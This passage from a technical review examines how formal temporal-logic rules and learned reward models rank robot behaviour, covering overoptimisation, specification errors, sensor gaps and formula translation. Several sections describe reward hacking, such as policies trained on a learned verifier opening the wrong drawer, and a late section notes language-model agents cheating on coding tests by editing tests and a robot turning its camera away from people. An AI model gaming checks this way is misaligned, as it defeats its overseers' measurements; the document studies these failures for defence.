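STL rules add deadlines, so the automaton needs clocks. In Bozkurt and colleagues' construction, an event that creates a new obligation can start a new clock. If a robot must return to the centre within 30 steps of visiting a target, each visit adds a list entry with the time elapsed and the state of that obligation. The policy takes this list as input instead of the full history. The reward averages over the open obligations, using the small-r scheme described above.

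The method limits the effect of margins by treating each predicate as true with a probability that rises with its margin and levels off at 1. A robot still gains from staying clear of a boundary, but a huge margin on one run can't offset a violation on another, the way it did for policy Q.

The paper proves that a policy with an expected return of exactly 1 satisfies the rule with probability 1. This condition is hard to meet because a return of 1 requires the full reward at every step, and a rule that includes "eventually" gives less than the full reward until the event happens. Both rules in the experiments require the robot to travel to two targets, so no policy can reach exactly 1 on them.

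Bozkurt and colleagues describe a return below the maximum as a lower bound on the satisfaction probability, but this cannot hold exactly for a fixed r. With r = 0.01, a run that first breaks a safety rule after 500 steps has already accumulated 99% of the maximum return.

The experimental results are better than the theory would suggest. The researchers trained policies for a cart with a pole and for four robot arms or hands, using one rule with the 30-step deadline and one without it. Their policies reached optimal or near-optimal satisfaction rates on the harder rule within 400,000 steps. Policies rewarded for robustness did much worse once the deadline applied, whether they were given the last 5, 50 or 500 readings or used a network with its own memory. The two groups differed in both reward and memory, so the experiments do not show how much each contributed. The researchers set both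 discount factors to the software's default of 0.99 instead of the two values the theory prescribes.

*TGPO* (Meng, Chen and Fan, 2025) removes the uncertainty about timing before the policy acts by turning "reach A and B within 160 steps" into a schedule such as "reach A at step 35 and B at step 120". A network that predicts future reward guides the search for promising schedules. The policy gains reward for approaching the current subgoal and for completing subgoals, and loses reward for breaking a constraint. Across five simulated environments, the method raised task success by an average of 31.6% over the best earlier method. It does not handle "or" or rules of the form "always eventually". Its reward is a weighted sum, so if the weights are badly chosen, the reward for progress can exceed the penalty for a violation.

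A third construction replaces the formula with a moving region. Jagabathula, Sangeerth and Jagtap (2026), in *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, use "tubes", regions that change over time and guarantee that any trajectory staying inside satisfies the rule. In the version with round tubes, the reward at each step is proportional to

tube radius − distance from the tube's centre

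This is positive inside the tube and negative outside. It gives feedback at every step, and the policy needs only its state and the time. But the learner maximises a sum over steps, so time near the centre can make up for a brief exit.

In the paper's test with a cart and pole, the trained policy briefly left the tube between seconds 10 and 12, when the rule required the cart to stay in a 1-metre target zone. Leaving a tube does not always break the rule, because the tube can be narrower than the rule allows, but the proof no longer applies to that run. Jagabathula and colleagues present the smooth recovery as a practical advantage and leave hard safety guarantees to future work, but if a tube is meant to keep a robot away from people, the robot could hit someone before it recovers.

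### From the best policy to the trained one

The best possible policy may still break the rule, especially in a long task, where each stage adds a chance of failure. If a task has five stages and the best policy completes each with probability 95%, it completes the whole task only 77% of the time and breaks the rule in the other 23% of runs.

Some methods give up the guarantee to make long tasks learnable. DIRL, a method from Jothimurugan and colleagues, splits a specification into a graph of subtasks. It trains a separate policy for each subtask, estimates how often each one succeeds, and picks the route with the highest product of success rates. In their warehouse example, a robot can reach region B through either of two corners, but only one leads there directly. A learner that focuses on the first subtask might settle on the wrong corner, while DIRL compares complete routes. It can still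 miss the best policy, because each subtask's training depends on where the earlier policies leave the robot. On a simulated pick-and-place task, DIRL outperformed earlier methods and needed fewer than 400,000 samples.

Theorems about optimal policies also assume that training finds the maximum over all policies. A neural network may be unable to represent the best policy, and its training can stall at a worse one. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2026) provides some evidence of how common this is. It introduces monitors that evaluate a finite-trace LTL formula on a scale from 0 to 1 and give the current value as the reward at every step, and it compares them with true-or-false monitors and handwritten rewards in 12 standard environments.

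Policies trained with graded monitors completed more of the task than those trained with true-or-false monitors in 11 of the 12 environments, sometimes by a wide margin. When the task was to swing a two-link arm upwards, completion was 95% with graded rewards and 5% with true-or-false ones. But training with the graded monitors failed to converge in six environments, and in four others it converged to a worse policy than another reward produced. Both types of monitor used a correct translation of the formula, so a correct translation did not determine how well the trained policy performed.

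Small errors by the network matter most for rules that begin with "always". Suppose a trained policy chooses a safe action 99.9% of the time, and each unsafe action breaks the rule. If the errors are independent, a run of 1,000 steps has only a 37% chance of satisfying the rule.

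## How reward models learned from human comparisons rank violations

Reward models learned from people's comparisons share the averaging and training problems of formal signals. Unlike formal signals, they also have no built-in requirement that compliant trajectories rank above violating ones. To test how much this matters, Karagulle and colleagues fitted weighted STL and two ordinary preference learners to the same people's answers in a pilot study.

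### A direct comparison

The eight participants compared only trajectories that obeyed the traffic rules, at the stop sign and at the pedestrian crossing. For each person and scenario, the learners fitted 35 of the 50 answers and predicted the other 15. The results are averages over ten random splits.

The two ordinary learners used a trajectory's robustness and how strongly it varied in each of five frequency bands as features. One was a Bradley–Terry model that gave each feature a weight. The other was a support vector machine, a classifier that uses the difference between two trajectories' features to predict which one the person would choose.

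Karagulle and colleagues then simulated 100 trajectories that broke the stop-sign rule, paired each with a compliant one, and counted how often each model preferred the compliant trajectory. In a second version of the test, they moved 50 of these pairs into the training data and tested on the other 50.

| Percentage of pairs ordered correctly | Weighted STL | Bradley–Terry | Support vector machine |
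|---|---|---|---|
| People's choices, stop sign | 77.0 | 75.7 | 76.7 |
| People's choices, crossing | 91.4 | 88.4 | 88.7 |
| Compliant against violating, after training on compliant pairs only | 100 | 40 | 31 |
| Compliant against violating, after adding 50 such pairs | 100 | 87 | 100 |

With eight participants, gaps of up to three points on people's choices are too small to show that one method captures preferences better. The gap on violations is much larger. After training on compliant pairs only, both ordinary learners chose the compliant trajectory less than half the time. Their inputs included the robustness, but it is never negative for compliant trajectories, so the learners had no negative values to learn from. They may also have extrapolated a harmless preference too far. For example, if someone prefers the quicker of two full stops, a model could rank not stopping at all even higher.

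Training on 50 examples of violations fixed most of this problem. The support vector machine then ranked all 50 test pairs correctly, though that result is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 6%. The test violations also came from the same simulator as the training violations. Weighted STL's 100% accuracy doesn't depend on the test sample because it follows from the sign theorem.

The violation test used one participant's answers and one scenario. The ordinary learners were small models with hand-made features, whereas current reward models are large neural networks. The test only ranked recordings, and nobody used the learned scores to train a car to drive.

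### What comparisons capture that formulas miss

People's judgements cover much that no list of rules contains. Someone watching two deliveries can prefer the robot that slows down early for a person carrying a tray, without defining "early" or thinking of trays beforehand. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position: Good Embodied Reward Models Need Bad Behavior Data*, give the example of a robot that tears part of a napkin while folding it. They also describe RoboArena, a benchmark in which people judge real robots and explain their choices, mentioning how stable a grasp was, how well the robot placed an object, and whether it took a shortcut that only looked like success.

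Comfort is similar. Karagulle and colleagues cite surveys in which drivers' preferences varied between situations, and a study in which people tended to want an autonomous car to drive differently from how they drive themselves. A designer could hardly guess such preferences in advance. A learned model can also fit preferences that weighted STL cannot, such as a liking for moderate clearance.

Many recent reward models need only camera images and a written instruction, so one model can judge many tasks without anyone measuring distances or writing a formula for each. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 such models on 1,117 videos of real robots. For the three best, the attempt with the highest final score was the most complete one in at least three quarters of cases, compared with less than half for a random choice. These three are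 accurate enough to be useful for selecting recordings.

### Violations missing from the data

These evaluators are weaker at detecting failures. Tian and colleagues compared three robot reward models with the human judgements in RoboArena. One learned from successful demonstrations and altered copies that stood in for failures, another was a prompted GPT-5, and the third learned from labels of task progress. For simple picking and placing, the models ordered 72 to 77% of pairs as people did. For tool use, the figure was 52 to 62%, where guessing would give 50%.

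In another recording, a robot had to lift a lid with two hands and put it on a table without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models gave high rewards. An STL formula could express the requirement to avoid the bowl with a single predicate, but it would need a measurement of the distance between the lid and the bowl.

Tian and colleagues blame the training data, which contains too few failures. Failures are expensive and sometimes dangerous to produce, and because most robots learn by imitating successes, researchers often discard the failures that do occur. To test this explanation, they gave the GPT-5 evaluator examples of failures. Written descriptions made little difference. Adding videos of real failures improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks, and adding a record of how the reward should have changed during a bad run improved it by about 10%, even on pouring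 and tool use. None of the three models had learned from human comparisons, so the experiment shows how missing failures affect reward models in general.

Liang and colleagues found the same weakness in newer systems. They marked the setbacks in each video, such as the robot dropping an object or putting it in the wrong place. When GPT-6.1 Sol judged a video as a sequence, it detected 24% of these setbacks, and 74% of the setbacks it reported were real. Other evaluators detected more but raised many more false alarms.

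Broken constraints were the hardest errors to detect. The general-purpose models often detected a dropped object, but they reported a setback after an object was placed at the wrong destination hardly more often than at any other time. Even the most responsive specialised evaluators detected at most half of these misplacements. A misplaced object looks like progress unless its destination is checked against the instruction, which a formal checker always does. No evaluator could report that the camera had missed the decisive detail.

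### Labels that favour violations or contradict each other

Adding violations to the data helps only if people label them as worse. Suppose 60% of raters prefer a rolling stop to a full one. A Bradley–Terry model then scores the rolling stop higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. More answers from the same population make this estimate more precise, but the rolling stop still scores higher. Karagulle and colleagues use the rolling stop only as an illustration. Their participants never saw a violation, so the study does not show how often drivers would choose one.

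Random labeling mistakes do less harm than preferences that labelers share. If everyone prefers the full stop but 30% of the labels are wrong at random, the reward model still scores the full stop higher by log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85 points. This holds only if the model sees many labels for similar pairs. With one label per pair, 30% of pairs are labeled wrongly, and with three labels per pair, the majority is wrong for 22%. A flexible network can fit these errors individually.

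To measure consistency, Karagulle and colleagues asked the stop-sign questions twice. Every method predicted less consistent participants worse, including weighted STL.

*RoDiF* (Vatsa, Xie and Jin, 2026) addresses wrong labels when training a robot policy directly on pairs of behaviours. It treats each label as a constraint that rules out every policy favouring the rejected behaviour, so one wrong label can rule out the policy people want. The method applies these constraints more cautiously to reduce the influence of inconsistent labels, and it needs no estimate of how errors arise. In simulated manipulation tasks, it maintained its strong performance when 30% of the labels were wrong. It cannot correct a preference that most raters share, because nothing in the data distinguishes that preference from any other.

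### The right order for the wrong reason

Even correct labels don't show why one behaviour is better, so a reward model can learn to rely on something that merely accompanied the preferred behaviour. This is called causal confusion. Tien and colleagues documented it in simulated robots in 2022. A robot arm that was meant to reach a target learned to fold up and spin very fast instead, although the reward model correctly ranked an arm that only folded below one that reached the target. Removing irrelevant inputs, such as the joints' speeds, greatly improved the trained policy. Some reward models with over 99% accuracy on test pairs still produced bad policies.

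Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*. A simulated robot had to handle the larger of two cubes. During training, the larger cube was always red in the picking and pulling tasks and blue in the pushing and placing tasks. The researchers then swapped the colours. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each reward model ordered correctly from images.

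| Task | One task, original colours | One task, swapped colours | Four tasks together, swapped colours | Four tasks with reasons, swapped colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick | 83.3 | 16.7 | 53.3 | 96.0 |
| Push | 100 | 61.0 | 86.7 | 100 |
| Place | 98.0 | 46.0 | 83.3 | 100 |
| Pull | 100 | 5.3 | 58.7 | 98.0 |

The pulling model dropped from a perfect score to 5.3%, so it had learned almost nothing but colour. Training on all four tasks together helped, presumably because red was right in two and wrong in two.

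The larger improvement came from stating a reason for each preference, such as "the cube is larger". The method represents each trajectory as a list of numbers, and a language model turns the reason into a list of the same length. The method then splits each trajectory's list into a part that points in the direction of the reason and a remainder. Training makes the first part account for the preference and pushes the remainder to contribute equally to both trajectories.

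Giving reasons for only some of the pairs also helped. In a version that used measured positions instead of images, a model given reasons for a quarter of its pairs ordered 78% of pairs correctly on the picking task after the colour swap, compared with 54% for an ordinary single-task model without reasons. However, a program generated all the labels and reasons, and people's explanations would probably be less tidy.

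The same thing could happen with the delivery robot. If every near-collision in the data happened in the narrow east corridor, a reward model could learn to penalise that corridor and would then miss a near-collision in the lobby. A formal checker with correct inputs would catch it, because the formula refers to the distance itself.

### Why a low error rate is not enough

Fluri, Lang and colleagues explain such failures theoretically in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025). They show that a reward model can have low error on its training distribution and still lead to a policy with high regret, meaning that the policy earns much less true reward than the best one would. This happens because average error gives little weight to rare behaviour, which an optimised policy can make common.

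Suppose the delivery robot pushes past people in 0.1% of the recorded runs. The true reward for these runs is 0, but the model assigns them 10. It correctly assigns 5 to all other runs. Its average error is only 0.01, and at least 99.8% of random pairs contain no mis-scored run. But the policy that maximises the learned reward pushes past people every time, so its true reward is 0 instead of 5.

A smaller average error can prevent this. The model misranks these runs only if it overrates them by more than 5, so an average error below 0.005 would be enough here. But the rarer the behaviour is, the smaller the average error must be. If the data contain no such runs, even zero error on the training distribution doesn't guarantee that the model ranks them correctly.

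Penalising the policy for moving away from its starting point reduces the danger but does not remove it. In theory, training with this penalty multiplies the odds of pushing past people by e^(5/β), where β is the penalty's weight. A starting probability of 0.1% rises to 1.2% with β = 2 and to 13% with β = 1.

### Optimisation that exploits errors

Overoptimisation occurs when further training raises the learned reward but lowers the quality it was supposed to measure. Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied this in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences and then optimised policies against those smaller models. The gold score first rose with the square root of the policy's divergence from its starting point, then levelled off or fell.

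Later work asks how much optimisation a given number of comparisons can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove the following limit for a simplified model:

average gain in true reward ≤ σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ measures how widely true rewards vary, K is the allowed divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of possible answers that suit a given prompt. The K term appears because a policy has to move away from its starting point to favour better answers. The M term appears because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the best of n random draws from a bell curve improves only slowly as n grows.

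With p = 1 and no limit on divergence, a thousand comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.9σ and a million allow 5.4σ. Aouad and colleagues conclude that the allowed divergence should grow with log(pM), since diverging further adds risk but no useful information. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, again using a large reward model in place of people, the results closely matched the predicted growth. However, the theory assumes that the rewards of different answers are independent, which is unrealistic for robot motions. It also concerns average reward, so it gives no bound on how often a policy breaks a rule.

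Wan and colleagues found that robotics researchers have barely studied how far a policy can be optimised against a learned verifier before the score stops tracking the task. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides one of the clearest experiments so far. Luo, Xu and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle one of several drawers, using rewards from Robometer, a general-purpose model that judges camera images. They trained other copies using the simulator's own record of task completion. The table also includes a repaired version of Robometer's reward, which the next part explains.

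| Outcome, percentage of runs | Before training | Robometer | Simulator's record | Repaired Robometer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the requested drawer | 17.2 | 27.4 | 31.1 | 31.3 |
| Fails and opens the wrong drawer | 14.1 | 25.0 | 15.7 | 16.0 |

Training on Robometer's reward raised successes and wrong-drawer failures by similar amounts. On a real arm, the wrong-drawer rate was 24% for policies trained with Robometer, 10% for those trained on the simulator's record and 8% for the starting policy. A second reward model had the same effect in simulation.

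Ordinary checks would have missed the problem, because task success rose and Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time. But it scored a success above a wrong-drawer failure only 54% of the time. Most of the other failures were attempts that achieved little, and these easy cases raised its overall accuracy.

Luo and colleagues explain the result with the formula for the best policy under a divergence penalty. Under weak optimisation, an outcome becomes more common exactly when its average reward exceeds the average over all the runs it can replace. Wrong-drawer failures had an average reward of 0.61, slightly below the 0.64 for successes but far above the overall average of 0.32.

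This can happen even when a scorer ranks every compliant run above every violating one. Suppose the delivery robot has three possible outcomes with these scores:

| Outcome | Score | Before training | β = 0.2 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivers safely | 0.65 | 20% | 54% | 94% |
| Delivers but nearly hits somebody | 0.60 | 15% | 32% | 6% |
| Gets stuck | 0.15 | 65% | 14% | 0% |

Safe deliveries always rank highest, but moderate optimisation doubles the share of near-collisions because near-collisions replace runs where the robot got stuck. Optimising for robustness could have the same effect, since near-collision D scored far above the harmless failure E. A reward of 1 for safe deliveries and 0 for everything else would avoid the increase.

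### Remedies and the missing guarantee

A designer can also use the averages in Luo and colleagues' explanation as a test before training. The starting policy performs the task a few hundred times, somebody labels the outcomes, and the reward model scores them. If a harmful outcome scores higher on average than the runs it would replace, training will probably make it more common. This test was correct in all nine of their studies, and in seven they made the prediction before training. It needed 120 to 512 runs of the task, compared with 5,040 to train a policy once. But it can only detect kinds of failure that the designer thought to label and that the starting policy already produces.

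To repair the reward, a program moves every object that the instruction does not mention back to its original position after each simulated run, then renders the images again for Robometer to score. Opening the wrong drawer then earns no credit. In a second task, the robot had to stack a red cube and ignore a similar one. Training on the original reward raised the share of runs that stacked the wrong cube from 20% to 69%, while training on the repaired reward reduced it to zero and raised success from 19% to 82%.

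The repair needs no human labels, but much like a formal checker, it uses the simulator's exact state and a list of the objects that matter. A cruder rule that gave no reward whenever an unmentioned object moved failed on the drawer task, because successful runs also nudged the other drawers.

Other remedies make training more cautious. Ensemble methods train several reward models and give their scores less weight where they disagree, while pessimistic methods lower the reward where there is little data. Aouad and colleagues cite a proof that a pessimistic method can succeed where the ordinary Bradley–Terry fit leads to a bad policy, provided the data cover the relevant behaviour. Without that coverage, every model in an ensemble may make the same mistake. For example, if larger cubes were always red in the data, all the models could learn to reward colour instead of size.

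*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains the policy against the worst possible true reward that still correlates with the learned one. Its policies performed better in the worst case and more consistently than those from an earlier method. This protection depends on how well the learned reward correlates with the true one, which the designer has to assume.

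Wan and colleagues describe checking a trained policy by scoring its runs with a panel of verifiers that were not used in training. If only the training verifier's score has improved, the policy has probably learned to exploit that verifier. They also warn that an alarm calibrated on a fixed policy becomes less reliable once a policy trains against it.

None of these remedies guarantees a correct ranking. Better data, stated reasons and cautious training all reduce errors on the behaviours researchers tested, but the network can still misorder others. The robust method protects a policy's average reward, which does not determine how any two trajectories rank.

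A designer can obtain the guarantee by adding the checker's verdict to the learned score:

score = 2 · (1 if the trajectory satisfies the formula, otherwise 0) + tanh(learned score)

Since tanh lies strictly between −1 and 1, every satisfying trajectory scores above 1 and every violating one below 1, whatever the network has learned. The learned part orders only trajectories with the same verdict, so it can still reward comfort and courtesy. Liang and colleagues suggest a related combination for robots, in which a reward model judges progress while separate checks verify conditions such as the destination. Both approaches require writing down the conditions and having a reliable way to measure them, work that learned reward models were supposed to avoid.

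## When the formula or its inputs are wrong

Adding a checker's verdict to a learned score guarantees that trajectories that satisfy the rule rank above those that don't, but only for the rule as written and the measurements as the robot recorded them. If either is wrong, any labels the error affects will be wrong too, and training will then steer the policy towards behaviour that scores well because of the error.

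### Mistakes in the formula

The easiest mistake is to leave a requirement out of the formula. The delivery rule, for example, sets no speed limit. Suppose a careful policy reaches the dock in time on 85% of its runs, and a policy that races down the corridor, just over a metre from people, does so on 95%. If both always keep the required distance, the racing policy has the higher satisfaction probability, so an algorithm with an optimality guarantee would select it over the careful one.

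In one task in the robot simulator ManiSkill3, a robot arm has to stand a peg upright on a table, but the built-in success check passes even if the gripper is still holding the peg. In *Video2STL*, Atasever, Azbijari and colleagues (2026) generated a stricter STL specification from a video, which also required the robot to let go and the peg to stay still.

Their specification then failed because a threshold was wrong. It counted the peg as upright if it leaned by up to 15.9 degrees, but the peg tips over at 11.8. A robot could meet the "upright" condition at 14 degrees and let go, and the peg would fall. The policy got the peg upright at some point in 59% of episodes, but only 5% of episodes ended with it upright. The threshold came from the method itself, which sets thresholds from recordings of successful robot runs, for instance at a value that 95% of the readings stay below.

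Time bounds can also be wrong. Suppose the delivery robot records ten readings per second, and the checker mistakes the ten-second window for ten readings. The robot now has one second to reach the dock. No run succeeds, so the labels depend only on how the checker ranks failures. If it ranks them by robustness, the run that gets closer to the dock in the first second wins most pairs, and the policy learns to sprint at the start.

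A conditional rule holds whenever its condition never comes true, which logicians call vacuous satisfaction. Suppose the designer writes that a robot which picks up a parcel must reach the dock within 60 seconds:

□(picks up parcel ⇒ ◇[0,60] at dock)

A policy that never picks up a parcel has a satisfaction probability of 100%, compared with 90% for a policy that always picks up its parcel and delivers it on time in 90% of runs. Training on satisfaction alone therefore favours the first policy, unless the designer adds ◇(picks up parcel) to the formula.

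Robustness can make avoiding the condition even more attractive. The score of "if φ then ψ" is the larger of −ρ(φ) and ρ(ψ). Suppose a robot must drive at 0.5 metres per second or less whenever a person is within 2 metres. A robot that slows to 0.1 metres per second near a person scores at most 0.4, while one that stays 5 metres from everybody scores at least 3, however fast it drives. A policy trained on these preference pairs therefore learns to avoid people, which may be harmless, but it gets little training in slowing down near them.

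### Mistakes in the recording

The delivery robot probably estimates the distance to the nearest person with a camera and a trained detector. If the detector misses somebody standing 80 centimetres away, the robot instead records the distance to the next person, who may be 10 metres away, and the score rises. Robustness protects against small measurement errors, but not against an error of about 9 metres.

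A policy can get better labels where the detector misses more violations, without driving any differently. Suppose the robot comes too close to a person in 2% of runs through the main corridor and 3% of runs through the dim east corridor. The detector catches 95% of these violations in the main corridor and 60% in the east one. The checker then finds violations in 1.9% of main corridor runs and 1.8% of east corridor runs, so the east corridor gets better labels even though it is more dangerous.

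The recording also leaves out whatever happens between readings. Suppose the robot records its position once per second and drives at 2.4 metres per second. It can be 1.2 metres in front of a person at one reading and 1.2 metres past them at the next, having driven through the spot where they stood. The recorded margin is 0.2, which is better than run B's. If the timing is left to chance, one in six such collisions produces no reading closer than 1 metre. A policy that can time its approach could avoid such a reading on every run, and driving faster would make this easier.

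Measuring only at intervals can make a robot that must "always keep your distance" look safer than it was, because the smallest recorded distance can never be below the true minimum. It can also make a robot that must "eventually reach the dock" look as if it failed when it succeeded, because the robot may enter the dock zone and leave again between readings. *Successive Convexification for Trajectory Optimization with Continuous-time Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic* (Uzun and Açıkmeşe, 2026) makes both points about planners that enforce a rule only at sampled times. The paper's planner builds the temporal operators into the equations of motion so that it can account for the time between samples.

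If the top speed is known, a checker that has only a recording can simply use a stricter threshold instead. When the distance between robot and person changes by at most v metres per second and readings are Δ seconds apart, the true distance never falls more than vΔ/2 below the smaller of two neighbouring readings. Requiring every recorded distance to be at least 1 + vΔ/2 metres therefore ensures that the true distance stays at or above 1 metre between readings. For a robot moving at up to 2.4 metres per second and people standing still, the threshold is 2.2 metres with one reading per second, or 1.12 metres with ten.

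### How well people read and write formulas

People can miss such mistakes even though formulas are short. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, began to suspect this after a research talk on robot planning. The speaker's introduction to LTL contained a mistake, and neither the speaker nor the audience, some of whom knew the logic, noticed it.

They first surveyed 90 students to find good questions, then tested two more groups of students and a group of researchers who had used LTL before. Participants translated short English sentences into LTL and LTL formulas into English. Greenman, Prasad and colleagues later put similar questions to other groups, including attendees of a symposium on the finite-trace version of LTL (*Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, 2024). The table gives the percentage of wrong answers.

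| Group | Participants | Writing a formula | Explaining a formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic students, first survey | 57 | 47 | 23 |
| Logic students, thinking aloud, first survey | 11 | 47 | 24 |
| Researchers, first survey | 29 | 28 | 15 |
| Engineering students before any lecture on LTL, later survey | 31 | 66 | 48 |
| Engineering students after the lecture, later survey | 24 | 63 | 39 |
| Symposium group, later survey | 24 | 34 | 20 |

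The questions differed between groups, and the engineering students' second test was harder than their first, so small gaps between rows mean little. But in every group, writing formulas was harder than explaining them, and a preference signal depends on the writing. The easiest task was deciding whether a given sequence satisfies a given formula, which is the step a checker automates. The symposium group got 8% of those answers wrong.

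In the first survey, the most common mistake in writing formulas was leaving out "always". Without it, "distance to nearest person ≥ 1" in the delivery rule would apply only at the first moment, so a robot that set off from an empty room would satisfy it whatever happened later. About half of the 57 students, and nine of the 11 who thought aloud, also believed that "φ until ψ" can hold if ψ never happens. Someone who believes this might write "stay below 1 metre per second until past the doorway" purely as a speed limit. The checker would then fail a robot that kept to the limit but turned round and went home without passing the doorway.

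These were quick surveys in which the students could check a formula's syntax but were not supposed to test its meaning. People with better tools and more time would presumably do better.

Approving a formula is a different task, because a reader has to consider every behaviour it allows. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested this with 62 people, 13 of whom rated themselves as familiar with formal methods. Each participant saw 30 small maps of a capture-the-flag game, each with an STL specification for one team's movements. They had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win, some of those plans could lose, or no plan could meet it.

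Participants answered 45% of the questions correctly on average. Half of the specifications in the question pool were valid, so someone who approved everything would have scored about 50% on average. Participants leaned towards approval, and they were wrong more often than right about specifications that allowed a loss. Those mistakes are dangerous because a designer who approves such a formula will train on it.

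Participants preferred the formula in English to symbols or a decision tree, but their accuracy did not differ significantly between the three formats. Familiarity with formal methods helped somewhat, but the 13 participants who had it were equally confident whether they were right or wrong. The game was artificial and the task was new to everyone, so the 45% accuracy is not an estimate of how engineers perform on their own systems. The result still undercuts the common claim that formulas are easy to interpret. Siu and colleagues found that none of 25 papers making such claims from 2012 to 2022 had tested them on anyone besides the paper's own authors.

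### Translating language and video into formulas

Designers can avoid writing formulas by hand. The survey *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) describes tools that accept structured English, drawings or free text, and methods that learn formulas from examples of good and sometimes bad behaviour.

Translation from English into LTL has become quite accurate. Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026) compared large cloud models with small ones that can run on a robot in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*. Their translator picks from fixed options instead of generating text, so it always produces a well-formed formula. They counted a translation as correct only if it was logically equivalent to a reference formula, meaning that exactly the same sequences satisfy both. The table gives the percentage of correct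 translations.

| Test | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Schön and colleagues' translator | Best fine-tuned local language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 678 instructions about places and objects | 91.0 | 88.5 | 80.0 | 80.1 |
| 1,992 sentences with formula structures absent from the training data | 74.0 | 73.3 | 66.3 | 52.2 |
| 599 commands for a mine rover | 97.2 | 96.2 | 95.4 | 83.6 |

A well-formed formula can still have the wrong meaning. On the first test, the translator's options could express 99.4% of the reference formulas, but it mistranslated a fifth of the instructions, almost always by choosing the wrong option.

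A translator that is highly accurate on single instructions can still make mistakes in a full specification. The driving experiment with Llama 2 used 15 rules. If a translator got each rule right 97.2% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get all 15 right 65% of the time. At 91% per rule, that would fall to 24%.

STL adds thresholds and deadlines, which give a translator more to get wrong. In *RESTL*, Fang, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama 3 model to translate English into STL. Its formulas matched the reference in 68.4% of cases on one dataset and 59.9% on another. This test rejects some correct translations because it requires the same symbols in the same order, and the base model is old. The types of error are more informative than the rates. An earlier version of the model translated "remains less than 0.3" as "eventually less than 0.3" in one example,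 and in another it dropped the condition that a car must be in reverse gear.

Confusing "always" with "eventually" can reverse a preference label. Suppose the delivery robot must stay at or below 0.5 metres per second from 1 to 3 seconds after somebody comes near. Runs G and H differ only during those two seconds, and the table shows the robustness of the speed condition.

| Run | Speed in the window | Correct formula, "always" | Mistranslation, "eventually" |
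|---|---|---|---|
| G | Steady 0.4 m/s | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| H | Brakes to 0.1 m/s for a moment, then accelerates to 1.5 | −1.0 | 0.4 |

The correct formula ranks G above H, but the mistranslated formula ranks H above G. The mistranslated formula gets every pair like this one wrong in the same way, so more labels don't correct the error, just as they don't correct for a preference that most raters share.

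Formulas can also come from videos. In Atasever and colleagues' method, a vision-language model watches a recording and lists the events and their order. A second query turns the list into formulas with blanks for the numbers. The method fills in the blanks using successful runs by the target robot, then discards any formula that too many other successful runs violate. On four manipulation tasks, policies trained this way met the simulator's success check at some point in 85.8% of episodes, compared with 81.5% for policies trained on the simulator's handwritten reward.

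The filter removes formulas that are too strict, but it cannot detect one that is too weak, because it never tests the formulas on bad runs. For example, "Always stay within 100 metres of the table" would pass. An experiment with a four-legged robot suggests that formulas can pass the filter and still train a poor policy. All six of Gemini 3.1's formulas passed, compared with four of the ten tested from GPT-5.6. Yet the policy trained with GPT-5.6's formulas matched every commanded speed, while the one trained with Gemini's failed on every run at 1.9 metres per second and above. The other training settings also differed, so the formulas may not fully explain the difference in performance.

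### Passing the check without doing the task

Language models trained on checkable tasks can exploit gaps like these. For example, the Llama 2 driving plan satisfied all 15 temporal logic rules but no longer waited for oncoming traffic, though one plan isn't enough to tell how common the problem is.

The training signal in Fang and colleagues' translator also has a gap. It combines four measures: whether the formula mentions the right conditions, whether its length matches the reference, how many symbols it shares with the reference in the same order, and how close its meaning is to the English sentence. A formula with "eventually" in place of "always" gets full marks for conditions and length, which carry 55% of the weight, and almost full marks for shared symbols. Only the comparison of meanings could penalise it substantially. There is no sign that the model exploited this, and in samples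 of 100 formulas, operator errors fell from 39 in the earlier version to 15. But the example shows that a computable reward can give a high score to a formula when a single wrong symbol changes its meaning. The four measures also reach the translator through reward models fitted to preference pairs, so its formulas still depend on learned rewards.

Testers have caught language model agents cheating on coding and other checkable tasks, some models more often than others.

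How much this applies to robots and temporal logic is debatable. A code test and a temporal-logic rule both compute a verdict from only part of what happened, so behaviour can pass either one without doing what was intended. However, a typical code test tries only a few inputs, and a program can pass by returning the expected answers for just those. A temporal formula covers every recorded moment of a run, which prevents that particular exploit. Some agents can also read or edit their tests, whereas a robot can rarely alter its checker, though it may be able to alter what its sensors pick up, for instance by turning its camera away from people.

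Cheating also depends on skill. An agent that understands a test can plan a way round it, while a policy trained by trial and error has to find the gap by chance. The agents' cheating rates therefore don't apply to a delivery robot. They are better evidence about systems that write plans or formulas for robots, since these are often the same language models.

### Finding and repairing mistakes

Defenders of formal rules can fairly answer many of these objections by pointing out that a designer can read, test and correct a formula, and that one correction fixes every case at once.

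Tools can make formulas easier to understand. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024), which expresses dangerous traffic situations in STL, describes a program called STL Debugger. A user types a formula, looks at signals that illustrate its meaning, often finds that it doesn't mean what they intended, and revises it. The researchers found it useful for correcting their own drafts, even though they had backgrounds in logic. For robots that follow spoken or written instructions, *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) recommends inspecting both the translated formula and the map that links each phrase to an object, since a correct planner is no use if "the red box" is linked to the wrong box.

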